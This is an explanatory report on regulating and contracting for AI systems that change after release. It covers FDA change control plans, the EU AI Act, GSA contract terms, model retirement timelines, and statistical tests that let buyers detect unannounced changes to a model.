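A regulator who had to approve every update would run short of time, just as a company's own reviewers do. Medical device law addresses this with the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), the most developed legal scheme for AI systems that change after deployment. The maker of a device lists the changes it expects to make and the tests each must pass, and a regulator approves this plan along with the device. The maker can then release any listed change that passes its tests without seeking approval again.

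The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a new submission for a significant change to a device unless a predetermined change control plan covers it (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*). *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) reports that approval can take more than a year for some AI devices. The FDA proposed the plans in 2019, and Congress authorised them in December 2022.

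FDA published its final recommendations in December 2024, in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). It reissued them under the same title in August 2025, and this current edition has the same three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators coordinate their rules, describes a similar structure for all medical device software, with or without AI, in *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026).

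Neither document is binding, and a maker can propose a different approach. Once FDA approves a plan, though, the maker must follow it. A company that departs from its plan may be selling an illegal device, which FDA can seize.

### The three parts of a plan

FDA's 2024 edition includes a hypothetical example of software that monitors intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when one becomes unstable. Its maker wants to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms.

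The first part of the plan, the description of changes, would state that false alarms must fall significantly and that the software's sensitivity (the share of unstable patients it detects) must stay within a set margin of the original's. FDA recommends listing only a few changes, each specific enough to test. The maker also has to say how often it expects to update the device, whether software will install the changes automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

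FDA expects most changes to be of three kinds. A maker might retrain the model on new data of the same type, make the device accept new inputs such as images from another brand of scanner, or improve performance for a subgroup of the patients the device already covers.

The second part is the change plan, which FDA calls the modification protocol. For each change, it covers four things:

- how the maker will collect and label new data, and keep the test data away from the developers
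- which parts of the model may change, and what triggers retraining
- how the maker will test the result, with the pass marks fixed in advance
- how it will install the update, inform users and monitor the device afterwards.

FDA asks makers to compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. This guards against bio-creep, the build-up of small losses over many updates. FDA's checklist also has security questions, including how the maker will stop anyone from maliciously adding or deleting data, how it will avoid bias if it reuses test data, and whether it has a plan for rolling back an update. FDA offers these as questions to consider and sets no minimum standard for the answers.

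The third part is the impact assessment, in which the maker compares the unchanged device with the device after each individual change, then considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. Retraining the alarm software and connecting it to a new sensor might each be safe alone, but the retrained model might handle the new sensor's readings badly. IMDRF also wants makers to keep monitoring the combined effect as they release changes, since they can only predict it before approval.

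### What falls outside a plan

A plan can't change what a device is for. FDA's hypothetical cases show where it draws the line:

| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care alarm | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity inside the margin | Predicting instability before it begins |
| Skin-lesion analysis | Two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum | A thermal camera, or a version for patients to use themselves |
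| Ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard |
| Feeding-tube X-rays | Higher sensitivity, and more types of X-ray machine | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |

In the alarm example, the maker retrained the model as planned and found that it could now predict instability. The plan didn't say how to test this ability, so the maker can't claim it without a new submission. In the ventilator example, the plan listed the change, but the maker had to use a different method to decide which answers were correct. FDA treats a listed change as outside the plan if the maker tests it in a way the plan doesn't list.

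Minor changes also fall outside the plan because they don't need a submission. The maker only has to document them. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new approval, though IMDRF notes that some countries may allow minor edits without one.

FDA will consider plans for devices that learn continuously and update themselves, but suggests that makers set clear limits on these updates. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that the August 2025 edition does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted model replacement.

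### When a change fails its test

If a change misses its pass mark, the maker has to record the failure and keep the device on its current version. The maker can try to develop a better candidate under the same plan, or ask FDA to approve the change separately.

The maker may test again only if an investigation shows that the failure had nothing to do with the plan. This is reasonable when, for example, a computer fault corrupted half the test images. But a maker who wants to release an update has a motive to find such an explanation, and each repeat gives a harmful candidate another chance to pass by luck. A reviewer should therefore ask to see every attempt and the reason for each repeat.

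A change can also pass its test and still cause harm later. The FDA expects makers to monitor safety and performance after each release, and asks how they would respond if adverse events became more common than with earlier versions.

### Fibresolve version 2

A published update to Fibresolve shows how a plan works in practice. Fibresolve helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs that is hard to tell apart from more than 200 other lung diseases. When scans are inconclusive, patients may need a surgical biopsy, which carries a risk of complications and death. In 2024, FDA authorised the first version, which used only CT scans.

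*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the update. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air they can breathe out after a full breath), and combines its result with the original model's. If any of this extra information is missing, version 2 uses version 1 alone.

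The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had IPF and 217 had other lung diseases.

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The plan called for a non-inferiority test with a margin of 10 percentage points. Both intervals lie well above −10, so version 2 passed. Both also include zero, so the study does not show that version 2 is better. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement was modest and not statistically significant.

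Because the comparison was paired, it also shows how little changed. The two versions agreed on 290 patients. The published totals imply that version 2 was right about eight of the other ten patients and version 1 was right about two. The negative flip rate was therefore 0.7%.

Part of this agreement was guaranteed, because version 2 repeated version 1's answer for the 29 patients with no record of forced vital capacity. Among the other 271 patients, sensitivity rose from 38.7% to 42.7%, which does not much change the conclusion.

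The paper also reports a McNemar test with a *p*-value of 1.00, but this does not show that the versions are equally accurate. As used here, the test compares how often the two versions give positive results. Both flagged 63 patients, so the *p*-value would be 1.00 even if one version were right more often than the other.

### What a 10-point margin permits

A 10-point margin is wide for a device that finds only 41% of cases. A version that found 31% would miss about a quarter of the patients whom version 1 detects. It would have only about a 5% chance of passing the non-inferiority test, but a version with a smaller loss in sensitivity could pass easily. In this group of patients, version 2 would still have passed if it had missed five of the IPF cases that version 1 found and detected one new one, which would have put its sensitivity at 36%.

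A second, stricter requirement was to show that version 2 had a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. With 83 IPF patients and the usual 5% error rate, showing that sensitivity takes at least 33 correct detections, so a version that found only 30 would have failed. The number needed was this high partly because the sample was small. With 1,000 IPF patients, a version with a sensitivity of 33% could meet both requirements.

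The way the company chose the margin is also a weakness. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues say they based it on the lower end of the confidence interval for version 1's performance. For sensitivity, that lower end was 31.0%, exactly 10 points below the estimate. But the interval's width depends on how many patients were in the study, not on how many missed diagnoses doctors would accept. With four times as many patients, the interval would have been roughly half as wide, and the same method would have given a margin of about 5 points.

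The same 10-point margin applied to specificity, where version 1's interval reached only about 5 points below the estimate. A 10-point loss would have raised the share of patients without IPF who were falsely diagnosed with it from 13% to 23%. IMDRF recommends pass marks that are "clinically meaningful", and a better margin would start from the harm done by a missed or false diagnosis.

The researchers tested version 2 on the same patients whose results had supported version 1's authorisation. This allowed an exact comparison, and 95% of the diagnoses were supported by tissue samples, which would be expensive to collect again. None of these patients were in the training data. But the developers already knew how version 1 had performed on them, and the test will become less reliable if versions 3 and 4 are tested on the same 300 patients.

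The data came from two US centres between 2005 and 2018, so the study can't show how version 2 performs on today's patients and scanners. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues list reusing the patients as a limitation. Adding even a small set of recent cases at each update would help.

Some of the paper's authors work at IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve, and outsiders can't easily repeat the work because the full design and training procedure are proprietary. These are reasons for caution, but the paper does report unfavourable results. Both versions detected only 11.8% of IPF cases among patients with well-preserved lung function, and version 2's specificity was one percentage point lower than version 1's when the researchers excluded three hard-to-classify diseases. The study is good evidence that the update did no large harm in this group, but weak evidence that it will help future patients.

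### Why few devices have a plan

Few makers have followed Fibresolve's example. Only 43 of the 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), according to a *JAMA Health Forum* study by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, as reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

The researchers also checked whether FDA's public databases described four elements of each plan. They found a list of changes for 90% of the plans, a protocol for 83%, arrangements for notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. All four appeared for 72%. Because makers can withhold trade secrets, an element missing from the public record may still be in the plan that FDA approved, but a hospital that buys the device can't check whether it is.

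Among makers that described how they would notify users, 70% planned to revise the labelling or instructions, while only 30% planned to contact users directly. Some hospitals may therefore miss an update unless someone rereads the instructions.

The three-year average probably understates recent use. Carvalho and colleagues counted 15 AI devices with plans by the end of 2024. If the two counts are comparable, makers obtained the other 28 in 2025, the first full year after FDA finalised its recommendations. Even so, *AEGIS* reports that makers generally lock their models after authorisation, and it puts the number of AI devices authorised by June 2026 at more than 1,500.

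Nobody has established why use is so low. Dabek and colleagues concluded that the barriers are still unidentified. They did find that companies with different levels of experience had obtained plans, which makes inexperience a less likely explanation. The other proposed reasons are conjecture, though some are more plausible than others:

- A plan takes time and money to prepare, and may delay the device's launch. IMDRF lists this among the challenges, and suggests adding the plan later, with the first change that needs approval. It gives no figures for the cost.
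- Makers can't tell whether a plan will save time. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* raises this possibility in an article based on a lawyer's view.
- Makers often can't foresee the changes they will want. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* identifies this as a problem for innovative devices in particular.
- Countries have different rules, so a plan that FDA accepts may be no use elsewhere. IMDRF published its document partly to reduce these differences.
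- Some makers may have no significant changes to make, or may prefer a model that never changes. In that case low use would not be a failure of the scheme.

The inability to foresee changes is the most serious of these explanations, because better guidance can't remove it. Interviews with makers that considered a plan and decided against it would help to tell the explanations apart.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

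The EU AI Act applies a similar idea to all high-risk systems, but in much less detail. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it must undergo a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

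Article 43(4) also contains an exemption for systems that continue to learn after they enter service. Changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications. It is less clear whether this exemption covers a system that its provider retrains offline every week, but the provider could still rely on Article 3(23), because its definition of substantial modification excludes planned changes.

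Carvalho and colleagues criticise the Act for leaving the boundary vague. It doesn't specify how much accuracy a system can lose before its compliance is affected, or how precisely a provider must describe a planned change. A provider could write a full plan like FDA's, or only that it will retrain the model regularly. Article 96 requires the European Commission to produce guidelines on substantial modification. In September, Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, still described the supporting guidance and technical standards as evolving. Until the guidance and standards clarify the boundary, FDA's three parts are a sensible model for a provider's documentation.

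FDA and the EU Act also differ on who checks the plan. FDA reviews every plan itself. Under the EU Act, the provider of a credit-scoring system carries out its own conformity assessment, so it may be the only one to approve its list of future changes. An independent body usually assesses medical devices that count as high-risk.

As Mills reported, these duties start in December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as credit scoring, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to Khan and Saeed, a 2026 amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI lets the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements for such products where other EU laws give equal protection.

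Medical devices in the EU must also comply with the Medical Device Regulation, which has no equivalent exemption, so an update that the AI Act allows may still need a new assessment under that regulation. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the resulting costs often lead makers to sell devices with models that never change. The reform itself would add PCCPs to the regulation, but only for changes that makers can anticipate when they apply.

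### Plans for banks, infrastructure and general-purpose models

The payments company could write a plan for its fraud filter even though no law requires one. Along with January's version, the risk committee would approve weekly retraining on the same kinds of payment data, a permitted range for the threshold, and the tests each candidate must pass. The company would go back to the committee before adding a new data supplier or using the scores to set merchants' fees.

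Approving changes in advance is harder for fraud filters than in medicine. Fraudsters change their methods in response to the filter, so the company will sometimes need an urgent change that nobody listed. Because fraud reports arrive late, some tests would have to use old payments. The FDA recommends a public summary of planned changes and testing methods, but publishing one for a fraud filter would help fraudsters avoid detection. The company could show the details to its supervisor or an independent auditor instead.

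Some infrastructure systems look like a good fit for change plans approved in advance. An electricity company could list seasonal retraining of its demand forecasts and the addition of approved types of meter, much as a device maker lists new X-ray machines. If the model controls equipment, the company should follow FDA's advice to test the effect of changes on the hardware as well as the software. Its impact assessment would also have to cover other connected systems, since a bad forecast can affect an entire grid. These suggestions rest on analogy, and experience with medical devices is still too limited to show how well such plans would work elsewhere.

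General-purpose models are much harder to fit into a plan than medical devices, which have a stated purpose that their makers can test each update against. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and retraining can give it abilities that its developer neither planned nor tested for. FDA's alarm software needed a new submission after it gained one such ability. Under the same rule, almost every major update to a general-purpose model would need a new submission.

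The original provider can also change a model without involving the companies that build products on it. Khan and Saeed point out that the company selling a medical product carries the legal duties but may have no contractual means of getting the documentation it needs. The company can plan only for changes it knows about, such as a move from one fixed version to a named successor, and its plan can include tests for its own narrow use.

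The developer of a general-purpose model could instead seek approval for limits on the model's behaviour that apply whatever causes it to change. Declared change envelopes work this way, but so far only for tasks with clear answers. Without a reliable test for open-ended chat, a regulator would still have to review most major updates one at a time.

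## What buyers and operators should require

Even when no regulator requires a change plan, companies can still put many of the same protections into a contract. The payments company has three systems to cover: a support chatbot that runs on a vendor-hosted model, a fraud filter that the company's own engineers retrain every Monday, and a support agent that keeps a memory of earlier cases.

### Terms a buyer can check

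A promise of "appropriate notice" is almost impossible to enforce, so each term below comes with something to ask for before signing and a way to check it afterwards.

| Requirement | Evidence to ask for | How to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | The vendor's definition of a change, and its notices from the past year | Compare the notices with the buyer's own monitoring |
| A fixed version | A dated version name, and the earliest retirement date on the platform the buyer uses | Request the dated name and monitor it for changes |
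| Tests on the buyer's own cases | Access to the new version while the old one still runs | Run both on the same stored cases |
| The right to delay or refuse an update | Wording on who decides, for how long, and what counts as an emergency | Decline an update during the pilot and see whether the old version keeps running |
| No training on the buyer's data without consent | A list of what the vendor stores, including ratings and conversation logs | Plant a few invented records and ask later versions about them |
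| Incident notice within a set number of hours | The vendor's procedure, and when the clock starts | Run a drill outside office hours |
| Rollback | A list of everything the rollback restores, and how long the last one took | Roll back a test copy and rerun the stored cases |
| Audit | The latest outside report, with the versions and dates it covers | Match those versions to the one in service |

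If a later model repeats an invented record, the vendor has probably trained on the buyer's data, but if it doesn't, that is only weak evidence that the vendor hasn't. Running both versions on stored cases gives much firmer evidence, because the buyer controls the cases and sees the answers.

The changes a vendor must tell buyers about depend on how the contract defines a change. The three changes that made Claude Code worse in 2026 did not alter the model's weights, so a contract that required notice only of new models would have covered none of them. A better definition also includes system prompts, default settings, guardrails and serving software. Vendors adjust serving software constantly, so the contract could require advance notice of changes likely to affect results and a monthly log of the rest.

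The buyer should also work out how much notice it needs. Suppose the payments company takes two weeks to test a new chatbot model, three weeks to rewrite its instructions and test again, and two weeks to release it in stages. That comes to 49 days. With 30 days' notice, the company would have to skip some of this work, while 60 days would leave 11 days to deal with problems.

A right to refuse an update usually only lets the buyer delay it, because the vendor can retire the old version. The contract should specify what happens if the new version still fails the buyer's tests when the delay ends. For example, the vendor might keep the old version available for longer or let the buyer end the contract without a penalty.

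### How the terms differ by system

| | Hosted model | Model the operator retrains | Agent with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls updates | Mostly the vendor | The operator | The vendor changes the model; use changes the memory |
| Terms that matter most | Notice, a fixed version, time to test | Signed data and provenance from suppliers | A log of every memory entry and its source |
| What a rollback needs | The vendor's cooperation | Saved checkpoints, settings, lists and code | The old model, plus a review of entries saved since |
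| What to delete at the end | Prompts, ratings, any fine-tuned weights | Training data, backups, perhaps the weights | Memories, search indexes and logs |

When the operator does its own retraining, most of these terms become instructions to its own staff. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a chapter from a training course on AI systems that process personal data, describes a common arrangement in which organisations retrain fully every month or year and make smaller updates in between when something is urgent. Small updates are faster, but they can cause the model to lose older skills and accumulate biases, which a full retraining may remove.

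The same chapter recommends planning for a system's retirement from the start. The operator should find every program that reads the system's output, because a forgotten connection to a retired fraud detector could keep sending customers false alarms. Weights can retain personal details from the training data, so an archived checkpoint may need the same protection as the data. Keeping old checkpoints for rollback can prolong this privacy risk, so the operator should set a date for deleting them.

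An agent on a hosted model needs terms that cover both the model and the agent's memory, because the vendor can change the model and an attacker can plant a memory. Fixing the model version protects the buyer only from the vendor's changes. The buyer should test the agent with a copy of its real memory as well as with an empty one.

### What official sources ask for

The most useful contract model among the official sources comes from the US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies. Its clause 552.239-7001 took effect on 19 October 2026 and binds contractors whose contracts include it. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the clause applies when the government buys a large language model, or a product in which one is a material feature, and government data passes through it. It would not cover a fraud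 filter. The clause overrides conflicting terms in the vendor's standard agreements. GSA issued it as a deviation from its existing regulation and has not completed formal rulemaking, so the wording could still change.

Law Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, a blog post aimed at private buyers, goes through the terms that concern updates:

- Before replacing or withdrawing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to offer its successor alongside it, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one.
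- The contractor must report any material change that degrades performance or truthfulness, or weakens guardrails, within seven days of identifying it. The report has to cover the change's purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and the harm it found.
- The government may run its own automated tests on the system as set up for its users.
- For agents, the contractor must supply a summary of recorded steps, including which models handled a request, which sources the agent consulted and which human reviewers had access.
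- When the contract ends, the contractor must delete government data and anything built from it, including fine-tuned weights, indexes, caches and backups, and document the deletion.

The right to test the system as configured is especially valuable because a vendor's demonstration may use different instructions or settings from those the buyer's staff will use.

The notice terms are weaker. Law Zava points out that "reasonable efforts" is not a guarantee, and the seven days start only when the contractor identifies the harm. A contractor that tests its updates carelessly may never identify the harm, and so never report it. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), GSA's June draft would have required 30 days' notice before any planned material change, and notice of incidents affecting government data within 72 hours of discovery, followed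 by daily updates. The final clause gives contractors 72 hours to report a material violation. A private buyer could reasonably ask for the June wording on both points.

The agent summary is also limited because, in the clause's words, it is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". It can show that the support agent looked up a refund policy before paying a customer, but not that it paid because of the policy. A buyer should also ask for every entry the agent saves to memory, with its source.

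*Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a voluntary guide from the US research organisation RAND, covers operators' practices more than contract terms. It divides a system's life into design, development, deployment and operation, and lists data provenance, change management and the integrity of model files as concerns at all four stages. One control that deals directly with updates is for operators to document and review all changes to training datasets, model code and configurations.

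This is good advice, but its single sentence leaves the operator to decide who reviews a change, what tests it must pass, and whether an agent's memories count as part of its configuration. RAND includes the control in its list for products offered to outside customers but has no equivalent in its list for systems used inside an organisation, although a bad update to an internal fraud filter can do just as much damage. RAND also ranks the control last of five by how much it might reduce risk, based on published lists of threats. Those lists mostly describe attacks, so the ranking probably understates the value of change records in cases like Claude Code, where there was no attack.

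The UK government's 2025 code of practice for the cyber security of AI is also voluntary, as is the standard that the European standards body ETSI based on it. Under both, developers should treat a major update as a new version and test its security again, and should help operators assess changes by offering previews and versioned interfaces. A buyer can make these practices binding by writing them into a contract. The 2025 joint US and allied guidance on data security is voluntary too, and is more useful for supplier contracts than for hosted models.

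In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners published voluntary guidance on AI in industrial control systems, which run equipment such as pumps and power lines. Under the guidance, operators should ask vendors where their products use AI, test AI away from live equipment, and keep human oversight and a safe fallback. These precautions matter more here than in most settings because restoring an earlier version of the AI can't undo a flood or power cut it has caused.

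### How long a fixed version lasts

Even a vendor with a clear policy keeps a version for a limited time. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It retired Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose name carries the date 29 September 2025, on 30 November 2026 after 61 days' notice. For its newest models, Anthropic gives an earliest retirement date about a year after release. A model can stay available past that date, as Claude Haiku 4.5 has. Its earliest retirement date was 15 October 2026, and it is still active.

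These dates apply only on platforms that Anthropic operates. A buyer who gets the same model from another company may have much less time, or occasionally more.

| Platform and model | Retirement on that platform | Retirement by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot, Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 September 2026 | Not before 5 February 2027 |
| T-Systems, Claude Opus 5 | 30 November 2026 | Not before 24 July 2027 |
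| Heroku, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 October 2026 | 15 June 2026 |

GitHub (2026) announced the withdrawal from Copilot, its coding assistant, on 31 July, 32 days ahead. The German IT company T-Systems set a date almost eight months before Anthropic's earliest one, according to its *Scheduled for Retirement*. The hosting company Heroku kept Claude Sonnet 4 for nearly four months longer than Anthropic did. However, it allowed only a month between deprecating nine open-weight models and switching them off, and it recommended the same replacement, gpt-oss-120b, for all nine. A customer who had chosen one for a particular strength would have had to test the replacement quickly or find another supplier.

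The payments company in the example needs 49 days, so Anthropic's notice would be enough but the other two, of about a month, would not. The company should ask for the dates of the platform named in its contract. The GSA clause reflects the same problem, since a contractor that resells someone else's model only has to pass on a retirement notice within five business days of receiving it and make best efforts to provide the successor when it becomes available.

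### Detecting an unannounced change

A buyer who has paid for a fixed version can check whether it stays fixed. The simplest method is to ask the same test questions regularly and compare the answers. The payments company could test its chatbot with 200 old refund requests that each have a clear right decision, since long conversational answers vary too much to compare.

The cost depends on how often the company runs the test. If each request uses 1,000 tokens of input and 300 of output, at $3 and $12 per million tokens, a run of 200 requests costs $1.32. That comes to about $69 a year if the test runs weekly and more than $11,000 if it runs hourly. The public project DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day on standard benchmarks, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

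*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity (2026)* uses one fixed set of questions for every model, so the buyer doesn't have to design a new test after each change. It combines evidence from repeated checks in a sequential test.

#### Do two services run the same model?

A statistical test can also compare two services, or one service on two dates, without knowing the right answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts to both, collect several answers to each and measure how similar the answers are. In its basic form, the measure is

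average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

If both services run the same model, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. Suppose two answers from the same service match at 80% of positions on average, but answers from different services match at only 70%. The result is 0.8 + 0.8 − (2 × 0.7) = 0.2. To check whether chance could explain this, the buyer can pool all the answers, split them randomly into two groups and recalculate the result, repeating this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give 0.2 or more, the services probably differ.

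In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints serving four of Meta's Llama models and found that the answers from 11 differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had published. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against a range of alterations. Buyers of open-weight models can repeat this comparison because they can run the published weights themselves. Buyers of closed models can only compare today's answers with those they saved earlier.

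*You've Changed (2025)* compares features of the writing instead. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 60% of the old model's sentences had fewer than 15 words but only 45% of the new model's do, the gap there is 15 percentage points. The method can also detect some hidden instructions inserted by an attacker, and changes in the proportions of answers from each model when a service mixes two.

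#### Inputs on the border between two answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a much cheaper test that needs only the first word or fragment of each answer. It relies on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. At temperature zero, a model should always pick the most probable word. But for a few inputs, two words are almost exactly tied, and tiny variations in the arithmetic can lead the model to pick either one. Even a small change to the weights tends to break the tie, and the model then picks the same word every time.

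The procedure has four steps:

1. Send many very short inputs to the model at temperature zero, three times each.
2. Keep up to five inputs that give more than one answer.
3. Ask each of these 50 times and record the answers.
4. At every later check, ask each one three more times and compare the answers with the record.

An unchanged model could give the same answer three times by luck. If two words are equally likely, the chance is 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%, so testing a single input would raise too many false alarms. The chance that it happens for all five inputs is 0.25⁵, or about 1 in 1,000.

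The table compares the methods on open models that researchers had altered slightly. Accuracy is the chance that a test gives an altered model a higher score than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Costs are for a year of hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | Accuracy score | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Similarity of answers | 0.67 | $146 |
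| Probabilities of the first word | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Inputs on the border | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The first three rows come from the earlier study, in which Chauvin and colleagues tracked probabilities. The last comes from the newer study, which used more models and alterations, so small differences between rows mean little. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the similarity test, which does better with other settings. At temperature zero, it scored 0.88 for $67 a year in the newer study. But these details can't account for such a large difference in cost.

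Chauvin and colleagues then checked 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight, a rate of about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, compared with 0.86 in the earlier study. The newer study covered cheap endpoints over a short period, so its rate may not apply to other services. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of the changes. The company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. Customers who read the changelog would have known, but a program that kept requesting the old name would have received the new model's answers.

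#### Where detection fails

The border method found usable inputs on 78% of 131 endpoints. It failed on two because the service hid the model's reasoning, including the first word. The method also needs control over the temperature, but the latest version of Anthropic's interface now returns an error when a request sets it, so buyers can't run the method as designed there. The probability test needs data that most endpoints don't return.

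Vendors can obstruct these tests, deliberately or not. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on one large gateway, which blocked the cheapest requests. A dishonest vendor could also recognise test questions and send them to the old model. Chauvin and colleagues think this would be risky, because other inconsistencies could expose the deception and damage the vendor's reputation. A buyer can make test questions harder to recognise by mixing them into ordinary traffic and regularly changing some of them.

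A cheap test that checks only the first word of an answer can miss a change that affects only long answers, and it can't show whether a change matters. It makes sense to run the cheap test every hour and the 200 refund requests every week, and to rerun the refund requests immediately after an alarm. If the results have worsened, the buyer can ask the vendor for an explanation. None of the providers that Chauvin and colleagues contacted gave one, so the contract should require the vendor to answer.

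### Gaps in current practice

Buyers rarely publish their contracts or test results, so most public evidence about practice comes from vendors' documents and from outsiders who probe vendors' services. Both sources suggest that vendors do not always notify customers of changes. Abraham and Bucknall also found that several vendors document no way to stay on a fixed version.

Some of the gaps are on the buyer's side. Law Zava argues that an evaluation window is "just a countdown" for a buyer with no test set. Thirty days of access to a new model is of little use if the buyer spends the first 25 deciding what to test. Buyers should also keep their test cases outside the vendor's tools. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation service to shut down on 30 November 2026, the same day that Claude Sonnet 4.5 retired, so a company that used both would have had to rebuild its tests while choosing a new model.

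Feedback is easy to overlook. The payments company's staff may rate hundreds of chatbot answers a week, and the vendor may train on those ratings, but a deletion record that lists only uploaded files would omit them. The buyer needs to know which ratings the vendor kept, which accounts they came from and which model versions were trained on them. Without this information, nobody could trace a poisoning campaign or honour a request to stop using the data.

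Once a buyer fine-tunes a vendor's model, it becomes unclear who is responsible for its behavior. If the model starts giving unsafe advice, the vendor can blame the buyer's data and the buyer can blame the original model. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's legal duties, but many fine-tuned models are not high-risk, and for those the contract has to say who is responsible. The buyer should run the same safety tests before and after fine-tuning and keep both sets of results. A fault that appears in both probably came from the vendor, and one that appears only afterwards probably came from the fine-tuning. The vendor also needs to say what happens to the fine-tuned version when it retires the base model.

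A small company that doesn't have the staff to test every update is better off negotiating for fewer updates than for the right to test each one. An officially approved plan for changes is not an easy substitute for testing, given how few medical device makers have obtained one.

### Why vendors resist some terms

Each model version needs servers even if few customers use it, and Anthropic lists 16 active models and two more that still run but await retirement. It says it retires models to make room for new ones, and acknowledges that this forces users to migrate and interrupts research. A buyer who wants a version kept available for three years should therefore expect to pay for it. Open weights are an alternative for buyers who can run them, since nobody can retire a copy they hold.

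Vendors also want to protect trade secrets. A full description of an update could reveal training methods to competitors or the fixed weakness to attackers. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) discusses a trade-secrets exception to the documentation duties in the June draft. The objection is reasonable for training methods but weaker for changes in the model's behavior. A vendor can disclose that the model now refuses medical questions more often without explaining how it was trained.

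The strongest objection to notice periods and a right to refuse updates is that they can weaken security. If every customer can refuse an update, some will keep running versions with known holes, and a vendor that must give 30 days' notice of a fix also gives attackers 30 days to look for the flaw. A contract can let the vendor release urgent fixes immediately, provided it reports them within a few days and describes any effect on ordinary use. The exception should cover only the fix, or vendors may use it for changes that could have waited. Limiting a release to the fix is easier if the guardrails are separate from the model.

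Contractors raised further objections while GSA was drafting its clause. The Professional Services Council, which represents federal contractors, called the duties that contractors would have to pass on to developers of open-weight models unworkable (PSC, 2026). A contractor can't easily impose terms on a developer who gives the weights away without a contract. The council also asked for phased deadlines and a lighter compliance burden. In *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, Will (2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

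GSA accepted some of this. Contractors don't have to pass on the requirements about origin, ownership and foreign control for certain open components, and *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that the final language includes changes industry groups had requested. Some commenters on the drafts were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice, according to *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026). The federal government is an unusually large customer, so smaller buyers may get more by choosing a vendor with good standard terms than by trying to rewrite bad ones.

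### The auditors due by 31 December 2026

Buyers may soon have another source of evidence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By the same date, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to set minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

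The commitments are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Buyers therefore know from the December deadline when an auditor should be in place, but not when to expect a report. A buyer negotiating in January could still ask who the auditor is, who pays for the work, what the auditor may inspect and whether customers will see the findings.

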